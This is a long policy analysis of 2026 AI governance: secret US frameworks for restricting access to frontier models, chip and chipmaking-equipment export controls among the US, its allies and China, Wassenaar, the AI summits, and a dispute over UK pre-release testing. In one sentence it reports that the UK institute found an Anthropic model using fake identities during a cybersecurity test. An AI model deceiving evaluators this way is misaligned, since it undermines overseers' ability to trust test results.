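The White House declined to tell Axios why it was keeping the framework private. The best argument for secrecy is that if the NSA published its test threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, much as Nvidia built the A800 to fall just below the 2022 chip limits. Publishing the tests could also reveal which kinds of cyberattack American officials fear most or know how to carry out. And companies are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep the model's details confidential.

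The need for speed is a reason to avoid a formal rule, but not necessarily a reason for secrecy. Congress can take years to pass a law, while the dispute over GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks. An informal process can adapt when a new model has an unexpected ability. It also allows officials to lift controls quickly, as they did with Fable 5. But officials improvised in June partly because they had no procedure, and neither company liked the result. Caputo and Curi reported that both companies pressed the administration to codify a procedure.

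Some of the criticism came from people who favor tight controls. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 chip rules, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules." Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House to explain how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, pointed out that the public can't judge the quality of the tests or see who helped shape them.

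Sacks objected to the restrictions themselves. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes his June warning that the United States would depart from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril." In July he described the performance of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as "concerning." His argument gets stronger as foreign models improve, because delaying an American model does less to stop attackers who can use a foreign one.

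In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarizes their argument that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. The White House had shown the text mostly to large companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

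Suppose a startup is about to finish a closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. OpenAI knows whom to call and can send engineers to Washington for two weeks. But the startup may not know that the rules could cover its model until an official contacts it, and a month's delay could use up much of its remaining money. Its investors can't estimate the risk of such a delay without seeing the rules.

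However, most small developers don't build state-of-the-art closed models, and the framework exempts open ones. The reviews will therefore fall mainly on the large companies that the coalition says the framework favors. The coalition has a stronger case on early access. A security company on the list of trusted partners can use the best model weeks before its competitors, and the competitors can't find out how to get on the list. The administration also hasn't made clear whether any allied governments could qualify.

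The White House would resolve much of this conflict by publishing the procedure while keeping the tests secret. Developers could then learn which office to contact, how long the review may take and how the government picks partners, without learning the score at which a model becomes covered. The order requires only the tests to be classified, so the administration could publish the rest without amending the order.

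## How allied governments and China decide

The White House could decide who used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 by dealing with two American companies, but it needs other governments' help to control chipmaking machines because the Netherlands and Japan produce some of the most important ones. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea."

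*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) found that the main allies could all restrict advanced chips and machines by adding them to a control list. But they generally lacked anything as broad as the Entity List or any equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to goods made abroad. Japan ran into this problem in 2019, when it began requiring individual licenses to export several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan's controls didn't apply there.

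The table shows who makes the main decisions about a new control. Cabinets and party leaders rarely publish their discussions, so the column on blocking is partly inferred from each country's system of government.

| Government | Who can start it | Who can block it | Who signs it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Foreign trade minister | Cabinet | Foreign trade minister | The minister, by a new order |
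| Japan | Trade ministry | Prime minister and cabinet | Trade minister | The ministry, by a new order |
| South Korea | Trade ministry | President | Trade minister | The ministry, by a new notice |
| Taiwan | Economy ministry | President and premier | Economy ministry | The ministry, by a new notice |
| European Union (common list) | European Commission | Member governments or the European Parliament | European Commission | The Commission, by the same procedure |
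| United Kingdom | Business and trade secretary | Cabinet or Parliament | Business and trade secretary | The secretary, by a new order |
| China | Commerce ministry | State Council (the cabinet) and probably party leaders | Commerce ministry, sometimes with customs | The same bodies |

An exporter applies for an individual license, and one ministry normally decides after consulting others. None of these governments appears to have a system of votes and successive appeals like the American one.

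### The Netherlands and ASML

ASML applies for its licenses to the Central Import and Export Office, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains. The foreign trade minister sets the policy and answers to parliament for the results. Officials judge each application individually, and China is their main concern in practice, although the Dutch rules don't name it. Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then the minister, told parliament in February 2024 that reviews focused on "the risk of undesirable end use," Sterling reported for Reuters. According to The Japan Times (2024), fear of Chinese military use led to the government's recent refusals.

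American influence on these decisions goes back to at least 2019. The first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence and persuaded them to keep ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. A Dutch defense ministry memo from October 2020 concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would someday face advanced weapons. The memo also cited an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so it is hard to tell how much the Dutch acted on their own judgment rather than for the alliance.

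The Netherlands, Japan and the United States reached an understanding on export controls at the end of January 2023 but didn't publish its terms. On March 8 the Dutch minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that she would require licenses for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than its extreme ultraviolet machines. The letter did not mention China, DutchNews.nl (2023) reported. The government published the order on June 30, and it took effect on September 1, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Schreinemacher used a provision of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods on public security grounds.

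Schreinemacher said the notice gave companies time to adapt, but it also gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government can also withdraw a license after granting it. ASML announced on January 1, 2024, that the government had partly revoked a license for two models, affecting a few Chinese customers.

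The Netherlands tightened the rules again in September 2024, when it required licenses for two more ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i. The change was limited because the United States already required licenses for some sales of these machines. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) notes that the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one. In April 2025 the Dutch extended the controls to some measuring and inspection equipment. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) describes this step as covering only a very limited number of goods.

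### Japan's trade ministry and security staff

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) writes the control list and issues the licenses. In March 2023 it announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, which took effect that July. Its minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan had no particular country in mind.

These controls were looser than the American ones. Reuters reported that Japan would not presume that license applications should be denied, so a Japanese company could hope for a license in cases where an American competitor could not. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still help Chinese plants make advanced chips, while Americans needed a license to do so. He also said that neither country was going to restrict named companies as the Entity List does.

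Japan had a lot to lose from stricter rules. China bought about half of the chipmaking equipment Japan sold in the first three quarters of 2024. Japan's trade ministry, METI, still proposed controls on 21 more items in January 2025 and added 42 organizations to a list of foreign buyers that might be involved with weapons of mass destruction.

The National Security Secretariat serves Japan's National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs. Since 2020 the secretariat has had an economic division that coordinates the ministries on matters such as export controls. Jake Sullivan hosted the secretariat's head, his Japanese counterpart, for the chip talks in January 2023, so the secretariat probably helped to negotiate the policy that METI then put into law. The trade minister isn't in the council's four-minister core group, just as the Secretary of Commerce isn't a member of the American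 council. The record of who argued for what inside the Japanese government isn't public.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's trade ministry licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses. Until August 2024, the Foreign Trade Act tied South Korea's control list to those of four international groups in which every member must agree. An amendment now lets the ministry also adopt controls agreed by a smaller group of countries. Allen and Goldston found that by March 2025 South Korea had not yet used this power to match the Dutch and Japanese controls.

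South Korea's government had reasons to hesitate. Customers in China, including foreign companies that assemble products there, bought roughly 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory-chip plants in China. But the government guards Korean technology closely for commercial reasons. Companies need the trade ministry's approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies," and in 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees over secrets reportedly worth $3.2 billion.

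The Chinese plants also depend on decisions in Washington, because they use American equipment. For years, BIS let them buy much of it as validated end users, a status for trusted buyers. In August 2025 it announced that this status would end at the close of the year, and it then gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual approvals for 2026. TSMC's plant in Nanjing also moved to annual approval. Yearly approvals give American officials a regular opportunity to ask for something in return, and the South Korean and Taiwanese governments have no vote on them.

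Taiwan's economy ministry issues export permits through its International Trade Administration. It keeps separate lists for destinations such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted organizations. TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei almost five years earlier because of the 2020 American rule. When the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in a Huawei AI chip in October 2024, the US Commerce Department opened an investigation. Taiwan controls where TSMC may send its technology, but American law has had more effect on which Chinese customers TSMC can serve.

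### The European Union and Britain

In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 sets a common list of goods that need an export license, and each national government decides on its own companies' applications. A coordination group, with one representative from each country and a chair from the European Commission, discusses how to apply the rules but doesn't vote on licenses. If one country has recently refused a sale, another must consult it before approving essentially the same sale, but can still approve it.

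A member state could therefore approve every application it received without breaking the licensing requirement. It can also add controls beyond the common list, as the Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Italy have done. Germany did so in July 2024 for some chipmaking equipment, and its officials told Allen and Goldston that they wanted to align with the American rules. EU sanctions can target a single country more easily than export controls can, but they need unanimity, so one government can block them.

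Britain's National Security Council is a committee of ministers under the prime minister. Its members run the departments that carry out its decisions. The business and trade secretary, not the council, is responsible for export licenses and takes advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. In April 2024 Britain added certain chip and quantum technologies to its national export-control list.

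Other ministers handle AI security. The technology secretary oversees the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation but can't itself stop a release. A minister in the Cabinet Office decides whether to block foreign takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI and chips. The business secretary had that power in 2022, when the national security adviser reportedly found too little reason to undo the sale of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip plant, to a Chinese-owned company. That November the business secretary ordered the buyer to sell at least 86 percent of the plant, so the adviser's view evidently wasn't binding.

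### How Washington puts pressure on allies

American pressure works largely because so much foreign equipment contains American technology. The December 2024 rule covered certain foreign-made machines if they contained any US-origin chip, and it counted chips made with American equipment as US-origin. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition effectively covers every chip in the world. The rule also applied to South Korean high-bandwidth memory sold to China from South Korea.

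BIS exempted countries that had equivalent controls, such as the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea. The exemption lets a government make the licensing decisions for its own companies, as the Dutch did for the 1970i and 1980i. If a government refuses to match the American rule, Washington may restrict its companies anyway, and the government then has no say over individual sales. Even a government that dislikes the rule therefore has a reason to match it.

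Allies have still resisted. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that American officials had asked Germany to stop Carl Zeiss from shipping China optical parts for chipmaking, but that the German government was reluctant. The European Commission objected to the AI Diffusion framework in January 2025, arguing that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The current dispute is over the MATCH Act, a US bill with sponsors from both parties. It would require the Commerce Department to restrict allied companies' chipmaking equipment if their governments didn't match US controls by a deadline. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a deadline of 150 days, while a House version from April, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), allows 240 days.

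The House version starts with diplomacy, and American agencies would have to report on the talks after 120 days. Commerce could extend the 240-day deadline once, by up to 60 days, if State, Defense and Energy agreed. After the deadline, it would have to impose controls on exports from any country that hadn't complied, require licenses for servicing machines at important Chinese plants, and send "is informed" letters to the foreign manufacturers. It could lift the controls for a country that later matched them, and would have to restore them if that country weakened its rules. BIS can now choose whether to pressure an ally this way, and the bill would take away much of that choice.

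The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners." On November 26 the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He said the US bill could stop ASML from doing any business in China. The company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese competitors to develop their own tools faster. That is plausible, but ASML would also lose a lot of money if its sales were limited.

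Congress may attach the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill in December. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has announced a direct appeal to Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reports that Dutch minister Sjoerdsma was making an urgent trip to Washington in the week of December 7. Lobbying the White House would probably not be enough, because the act would limit what the administration could concede.

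### A war game about trade

Pressure may also work less well if allies doubt that Washington will keep to its own policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, encountered this problem in a war game on March 17, 2025. *Game Over?* (Kilcrease and Gertz, 2025) describes the game, in which former trade officials and other experts played the United States, China, Europe, North America and the rest of the world over three turns. The organizers imposed high American tariffs, let the teams negotiate, and could overrule the American team by acting as President Trump.

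The Europe and North America teams were willing to cooperate against China in a deal to lower the tariffs, and offered measures such as tougher screening of Chinese investment. Midway through the game, the organizers posted a message as Trump announcing that he would seek a "big, beautiful deal" with China. The American team withdrew or paused its harshest measures against China, and the other teams stopped working on theirs until they knew what Trump wanted. Some measures survived in the final agreements, but they were much weaker.

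At a later CNAS event, Emily Kilcrease said that other countries "froze" their efforts to reduce their dependence on China once the United States stopped pushing. Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China If US Eases* reports that she thought Japan and the Netherlands would therefore have to ask how durable the American position was. By then the Trump administration had promised to license the H20.

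The evidence is limited because CNAS ran the game only once, and it was about tariffs rather than chip controls. Kilcrease and Gertz warn against treating its outcome as a prediction. The organizers introduced the policy change, so the game can't show how likely such a change is, but it does show how experienced people expected governments to react.

Allied doubts also began before Trump returned to office. Just Security reports that allies became more skeptical of the Biden administration's security arguments as the controls grew into a broader contest over AI. In the game, the teams offered to cooperate while under heavy tariff pressure. This suggests that allies may go along with demands they resent if Washington keeps them consistent.

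### Who decides in China

China adopted its Export Control Law in 2020, modeling it heavily on the American system. The law lets the government require licenses even for unlisted goods if an export could endanger "national security or national interests," terms it largely leaves undefined. The commerce ministry licenses civilian goods with military uses and can consult other departments. Regulations from 2024 give the ministry 45 working days to decide. A company can ask for a review of a refusal, but the result of that review is final.

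The State Council, sometimes with the Central Military Commission, must approve temporary controls on unlisted goods and bans on exports. The Communist Party leadership is above both bodies. Xi Jinping chairs the party's Central National Security Commission, which coordinates security policy and rarely publishes its decisions. In May 2023 it called for better security governance of AI. It has not published a decision on rare earths or American chips, so its role in those decisions is an inference.

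In April 2025 China's commerce ministry began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths to any country. CSIS reports that exports slowed immediately and then stopped in mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The ministry apparently didn't need a new regulation to stop them, because it could withhold licenses. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April requirement remains in force and was never part of the truce.

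The October 2025 controls added five more rare earths and some processing technology and battery materials. China also copied American methods by covering some foreign goods made with Chinese technology, and companies at least half-owned by restricted ones. According to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), the suspended package consists of six notices. The commerce ministry issued four with the customs administration and two alone. On November 9, 2026, the ministry extended the suspension by two months, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported.

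Official notices sometimes suggest that a higher authority made a decision, without naming it. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports "upon approval." The ministry kept a separate ban on sales of dual-use goods to the American military.

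| Decision | What is on the record | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for rare earths | The commerce ministry issues them | Leaders can slow or speed them up during trade talks |
| New controls in April and October 2025 | The ministry signed them, in most cases with customs | Xi or other party leaders approved them beforehand |
| Suspensions in November 2026 | The ministry announced them, one of them "upon approval" | The State Council or party leaders gave the approval |
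| Guidance against American chips | Press reports describe instructions from several agencies | A higher body coordinated the agencies |

American allies have to weigh these powers too. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China restricted exports to Japan. Over the next two months, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell 43 percent and rare-earth shipments fell 78 percent, according to CSIS. A Japanese official considering new limits on chipmaking equipment therefore has to estimate Chinese retaliation as well as lost sales.

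China's campaign against American chips has relied mainly on private guidance to Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. A remark by Howard Lutnick may have helped start the campaign. According to the Financial Times, senior Chinese officials were insulted when he talked about getting China's developers "addicted" to American technology.

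Private guidance is easy to change. When Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s in August 2026, it didn't have to repeal a published ban. But a Chinese company planning a data center has no written rule showing how long the permission will last, and no formal refusal to challenge if officials tell it to stop buying.

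## What multilateral forums can and cannot decide

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for export controls, can change its lists only if all 42 members agree. Governments agreed to create it in 1995, and it covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. Chinese officials, by contrast, can change their private guidance on chips without consulting other governments.

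### The consensus rule

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a stricter group called COCOM, in which any member could veto another's sale of listed technology to the Soviet bloc. The 17 members closed it in March 1994 and brought former opponents into its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia was one of the 33 founding members, but China has never joined.

According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's description of its procedure, experts from member governments work on the technical lists, and a plenary meeting in Vienna, usually in December, decides by consensus. The deliberations are confidential. Members then write the new entries into their own laws and decide for themselves whether to grant each license. Every six months, they tell each other about some of the sales they have approved or refused.

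Any member can block a new entry on the control list, but each member decides which licenses it grants. Suppose Japan proposes listing a machine that etches circuits onto advanced chips. If Russia alone objects, the proposal fails. If Russia agrees, every member is supposed to require a license for the machine, but the Dutch government can still approve a sale to China that BIS would have refused.

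Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members either, although TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan and BIS's November 2026 rule singles out Singapore and Malaysia. Governments outside the group can still copy its lists. *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026) calls the lists "a public good" and mentions regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Molnár heads the group's secretariat, so he has reason to stress its reach.

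### Why the 2022 chip controls did not come from Vienna

The usual explanation for the blocked updates is Russia. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that Russia has vetoed updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Admitting new members also requires consensus. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that one member, which the European Commission didn't name, blocked Albania from joining.

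The group has kept working on less contentious items. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment, among others, but doesn't mention AI chips. The members also dropped some temperature sensors that they no longer considered militarily significant.

The 2022 controls probably wouldn't have come from the Wassenaar Arrangement even if Russia had not been a member. They were aimed at China, while the Arrangement, under its own terms, "is not directed against any state or group of states." They also set a presumption of denial for many sales, a decision the Arrangement leaves to each government. The United States had already spent months trying to persuade just two other members, Japan and the Netherlands, to restrict chipmaking equipment, and getting agreement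 from 41 would have been much harder.

Timing was another problem. When BIS issued the controls in October 2022, the H100 was already in full production and the next plenary was about two months away. Members would then have needed more time to change their laws. Raising the H100 in Vienna would also have revealed U.S. plans to Russia, which could have passed them to China.

American and European officials have discussed excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one" that WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) traces to a US-EU meeting in January 2024. Expelling Russia would be difficult because the group makes every decision by consensus and would presumably need Russia's agreement. Like-minded members can more easily agree on controls outside the group.

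### Matching lists without a common vote

Controls that a few governments match in this way are called plurilateral, as opposed to the multilateral controls of a standing body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States set up a system for plurilateral controls in September 2024, with a rule that covered quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, industrial 3D printing and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies* (2024) describes the rule as largely an attempt to slow AI development in China and other rival countries.

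BIS required a license to send these items anywhere in the world, then exempted countries that had adopted equivalent controls. It decides item by item which countries qualify, as EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* explains. The first exempt countries were close allies in Western Europe, plus Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*.

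The table shows what happens to an American company that wants to export a newly listed quantum computer, if Japan has an equivalent control on that model and South Korea doesn't.

| Destination | License needed? | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No | |
| South Korea | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| India | Yes | Case by case |
| China | Yes | Presumption of denial |

South Korea can spare its buyers the paperwork by adding the item to its control list, as its 2024 trade-law amendment allows. The incentive to do so is modest because BIS would normally approve the sales anyway.

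BIS also avoided some disruption to companies. According to ArentFox Schiff, foreign employees who already had access to the newly controlled technology could keep that access without a license. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic included no such allowance.

In a plurilateral system, one government can't stop the others from acting, but the countries may control slightly different items. Hogan Lovells names seven EU countries that made national lists of emerging technologies, and notes that the wording and coverage may differ. The exemption also doesn't require a country to refuse the sales that the United States would refuse. A government could match the American list exactly and then license sales to China generously, although BIS could respond by ending the exemption.

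### What the AI forums have produced

The Wassenaar Arrangement at least produces lists that its members put into law. The international forums on AI have produced declarations, reports and joint tests, none of which binds a government or a company.

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. The summit also led to an international scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the first version of the report appeared before the next summit. At that summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and to stop developing a model if they couldn't keep those risks within their own limits.

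At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity," according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. That same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats these steps as a move toward American priorities.

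The United States, Britain and China joined more than 80 countries in endorsing the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration was voluntary and focused on spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He could sign the declaration without contradicting that position because it created no binding rules or institutions.

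The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The code asks developers, for example, to protect their models' weights against theft. Since 2025 the OECD, an economic organization of mostly rich countries, has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code.

The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum but the least connection to security decisions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments, which is planned to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. Both are limited to nonmilitary matters. The panel may summarize evidence but can't recommend particular policies, so it could describe how unevenly chips are distributed around the world but couldn't recommend that BIS license more exports. The Assembly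 approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

AI safety institutes or similar offices from ten governments formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. They have run joint tests to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model, a problem that gets worse when the tests are in different languages. In late 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

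The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India followed during the New Delhi summit in February. Pax Silica comes closest to export controls, because its members declare that they will protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. But a company supplying Nvidia chips to a data center in Abu Dhabi still needs whatever license BIS requires, even though the Emirates is a member.

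| Forum | Who opposed it or stayed out | Effect on chips | Effect on model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | United States and Britain, in Paris | None | Voluntary promises of early testing |
| G7 code | China is not a member | None | Asks developers to guard weights |
| UN panel and dialogue | United States voted against the panel | None | None |
| Institutes' network | China is not a member | None | Shared testing methods |
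| Pax Silica | China is outside; the Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the launch without signing | General promises to protect supply chains | None |

### When governments restrict first

Multilateral forums sometimes adopt controls that security officials have already introduced. While Russia blocked new entries to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, Dutch, French, Spanish and other officials wrote national lists. The European Union later added controls from these lists to its common list, but it needed a legal workaround because the Commission had maintained that it generally couldn't add items independently of groups such as Wassenaar, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

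More than half of the EU's members ended up with extra controls, and the Commission warned of an "incoherent patchwork." A company could move a product from a country that controlled it to one that didn't, then export it from there.

EU law lets the Commission update the common list to match commitments that member states have accepted in international groups. The provision, as described in Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, doesn't explicitly require the group itself to agree. On May 23, 2025, all the EU governments told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement." The European Commission (2025) cited this as a basis for adding items that Russia's behavior had kept off the international list. Neither the Parliament nor the member governments stopped the change, though a skeptic could object that Wassenaar commitments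 should come from Wassenaar itself.

The EU's new export-control list was published on November 14, 2025. It covers quantum computers, some chipmaking and testing equipment, and advanced computing chips, and it applies in all 27 EU countries, including Cyprus, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. By then, the Dutch controls on ASML's deep ultraviolet machines had been in force for more than two years. National officials still decide on each license, so EU countries control the same items but have no common policy toward China.

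### When forums supply the tests

Before officials can restrict a model because it is dangerous, someone has to measure the danger. Britain and the United States both announced institutes to do this at the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in November 2024 that the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. It had already published Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use.

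The American institute, now called CAISI, later tested GPT-5.6 and Fable 5's safeguards while officials were deciding who could use those models. Without the institute, Commerce would have had to find testers in the middle of the dispute. How much CAISI influenced the decisions is unclear, because the government hasn't published the results or said how much weight it gave them. The National Security Agency's tests are classified, so some testing methods could pass from the international network to security agencies without outsiders knowing.

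Multilateral forums can also give countries shared definitions. BIS and the EU organize most of their dual-use lists around Wassenaar categories, so a Dutch and an American official discussing "category 3" both mean electronics. BIS put its controls on AI chips in that category, though it set the performance thresholds itself. Shared definitions make it easier to check whether two countries restrict the same chip, but they don't settle whether a sale is dangerous.

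### The request concerning British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing American models before release under voluntary agreements until the White House interrupted this cooperation in September 2026. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had said that summer that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model, Sandle reported for Reuters. Britain had no law that could make the companies continue to provide access.

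Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out when it released Mythos 5.1 in early September. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had limited the model to American organizations and said it was working with the US government to admit more US and foreign partners. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic."

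The institute had found in July that the earlier Mythos 5 used fake identities during a cybersecurity test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not explain the exclusion or connect it to that finding. There is no evidence that Anthropic excluded the institute to avoid a critical tester, and the American restrictions offer a simpler explanation.

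On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The same White House office had helped ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment to at least one of the two outlets.

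A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official noted that the developers were American and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." But the British institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model around its release at the start of September. American testers may have finished with Astra first. If not, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

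Some accounts say Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request, but Jones was reporting the exclusion by September 9, two weeks before Politico's story. Either the White House had made an earlier request that didn't become public, or Anthropic held back the model for another reason, such as its existing talks with the government about partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) instead links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22.

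The security argument for the request has some force. A model that finds software flaws could reveal weaknesses in American government systems, and US agencies would want to repair them before giving another government access to it. But the request delayed a second group of experienced testers, whose findings are most useful before release, when a developer can still change the model without disrupting customers. Asking both governments to test at once under agreed security rules would have reduced the delay.

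The British government stayed cautious in public. Henry de Zoete, director of the institute, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Narayan lobbied the Americans privately, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which draws on The Telegraph and The Guardian. He had told Sandle earlier that Britain would consider regulation if it seemed likely to help. A law requiring tests before a model's sale in Britain might have given him more leverage, but companies could have responded by launching there late.

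On October 11, 17 days after Politico's story, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again share unreleased models with the British institute. The change also covered models from Google DeepMind, which the September reports hadn't named. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites only The Telegraph for the change. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately reply to Reuters.

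The reason the White House changed its mind is unknown. Narayan's lobbying may have worked, or the American agencies may have finished their tests. A broader shift in favor of international oversight seems less likely, because Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) notes Trump's view that "globalist" organizations shouldn't interfere in the development of American models.

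Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but other accounts describe a request, and no legal order is public. The cyber director's office could start the restriction, and the White House could end it, without signing a rule. The companies could in principle have refused. The British government, whose testers lost access, had no formal part in either decision.

### Sideshow or groundwork

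The episode supports the view that the forums matter little. Britain gained early access to models through Bletchley, and one White House office could suspend that access with a request. The other major decisions also began outside the forums, and none had to wait for a summit or a UN panel. American officials planned the 2022 chip controls themselves, Trump approved the H200 sales after lobbying by Nvidia, and Commerce restricted Fable 5 by letter.

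The opposite view is that forums matter earlier, when governments are working out what they are worried about and how to measure it. Molnár argues that common control lists build confidence and help governments cooperate. The European list gives this some support because, according to Mondaq, it includes items that most Wassenaar members supported but a few blocked. European governments could therefore use the members' technical work after the formal decision failed.

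That argument is stronger for technical groups than for summits. Engineers can use a definition of a quantum computer or a test of hacking ability, but it is hard to find a license decision that depended on a declaration about trustworthy AI. Defenders of the summits can reply that Bletchley prompted governments to set up the testing institutes. Britain and the United States might have created them anyway because the models were improving so quickly, but perhaps not at the same time or with such close ties.

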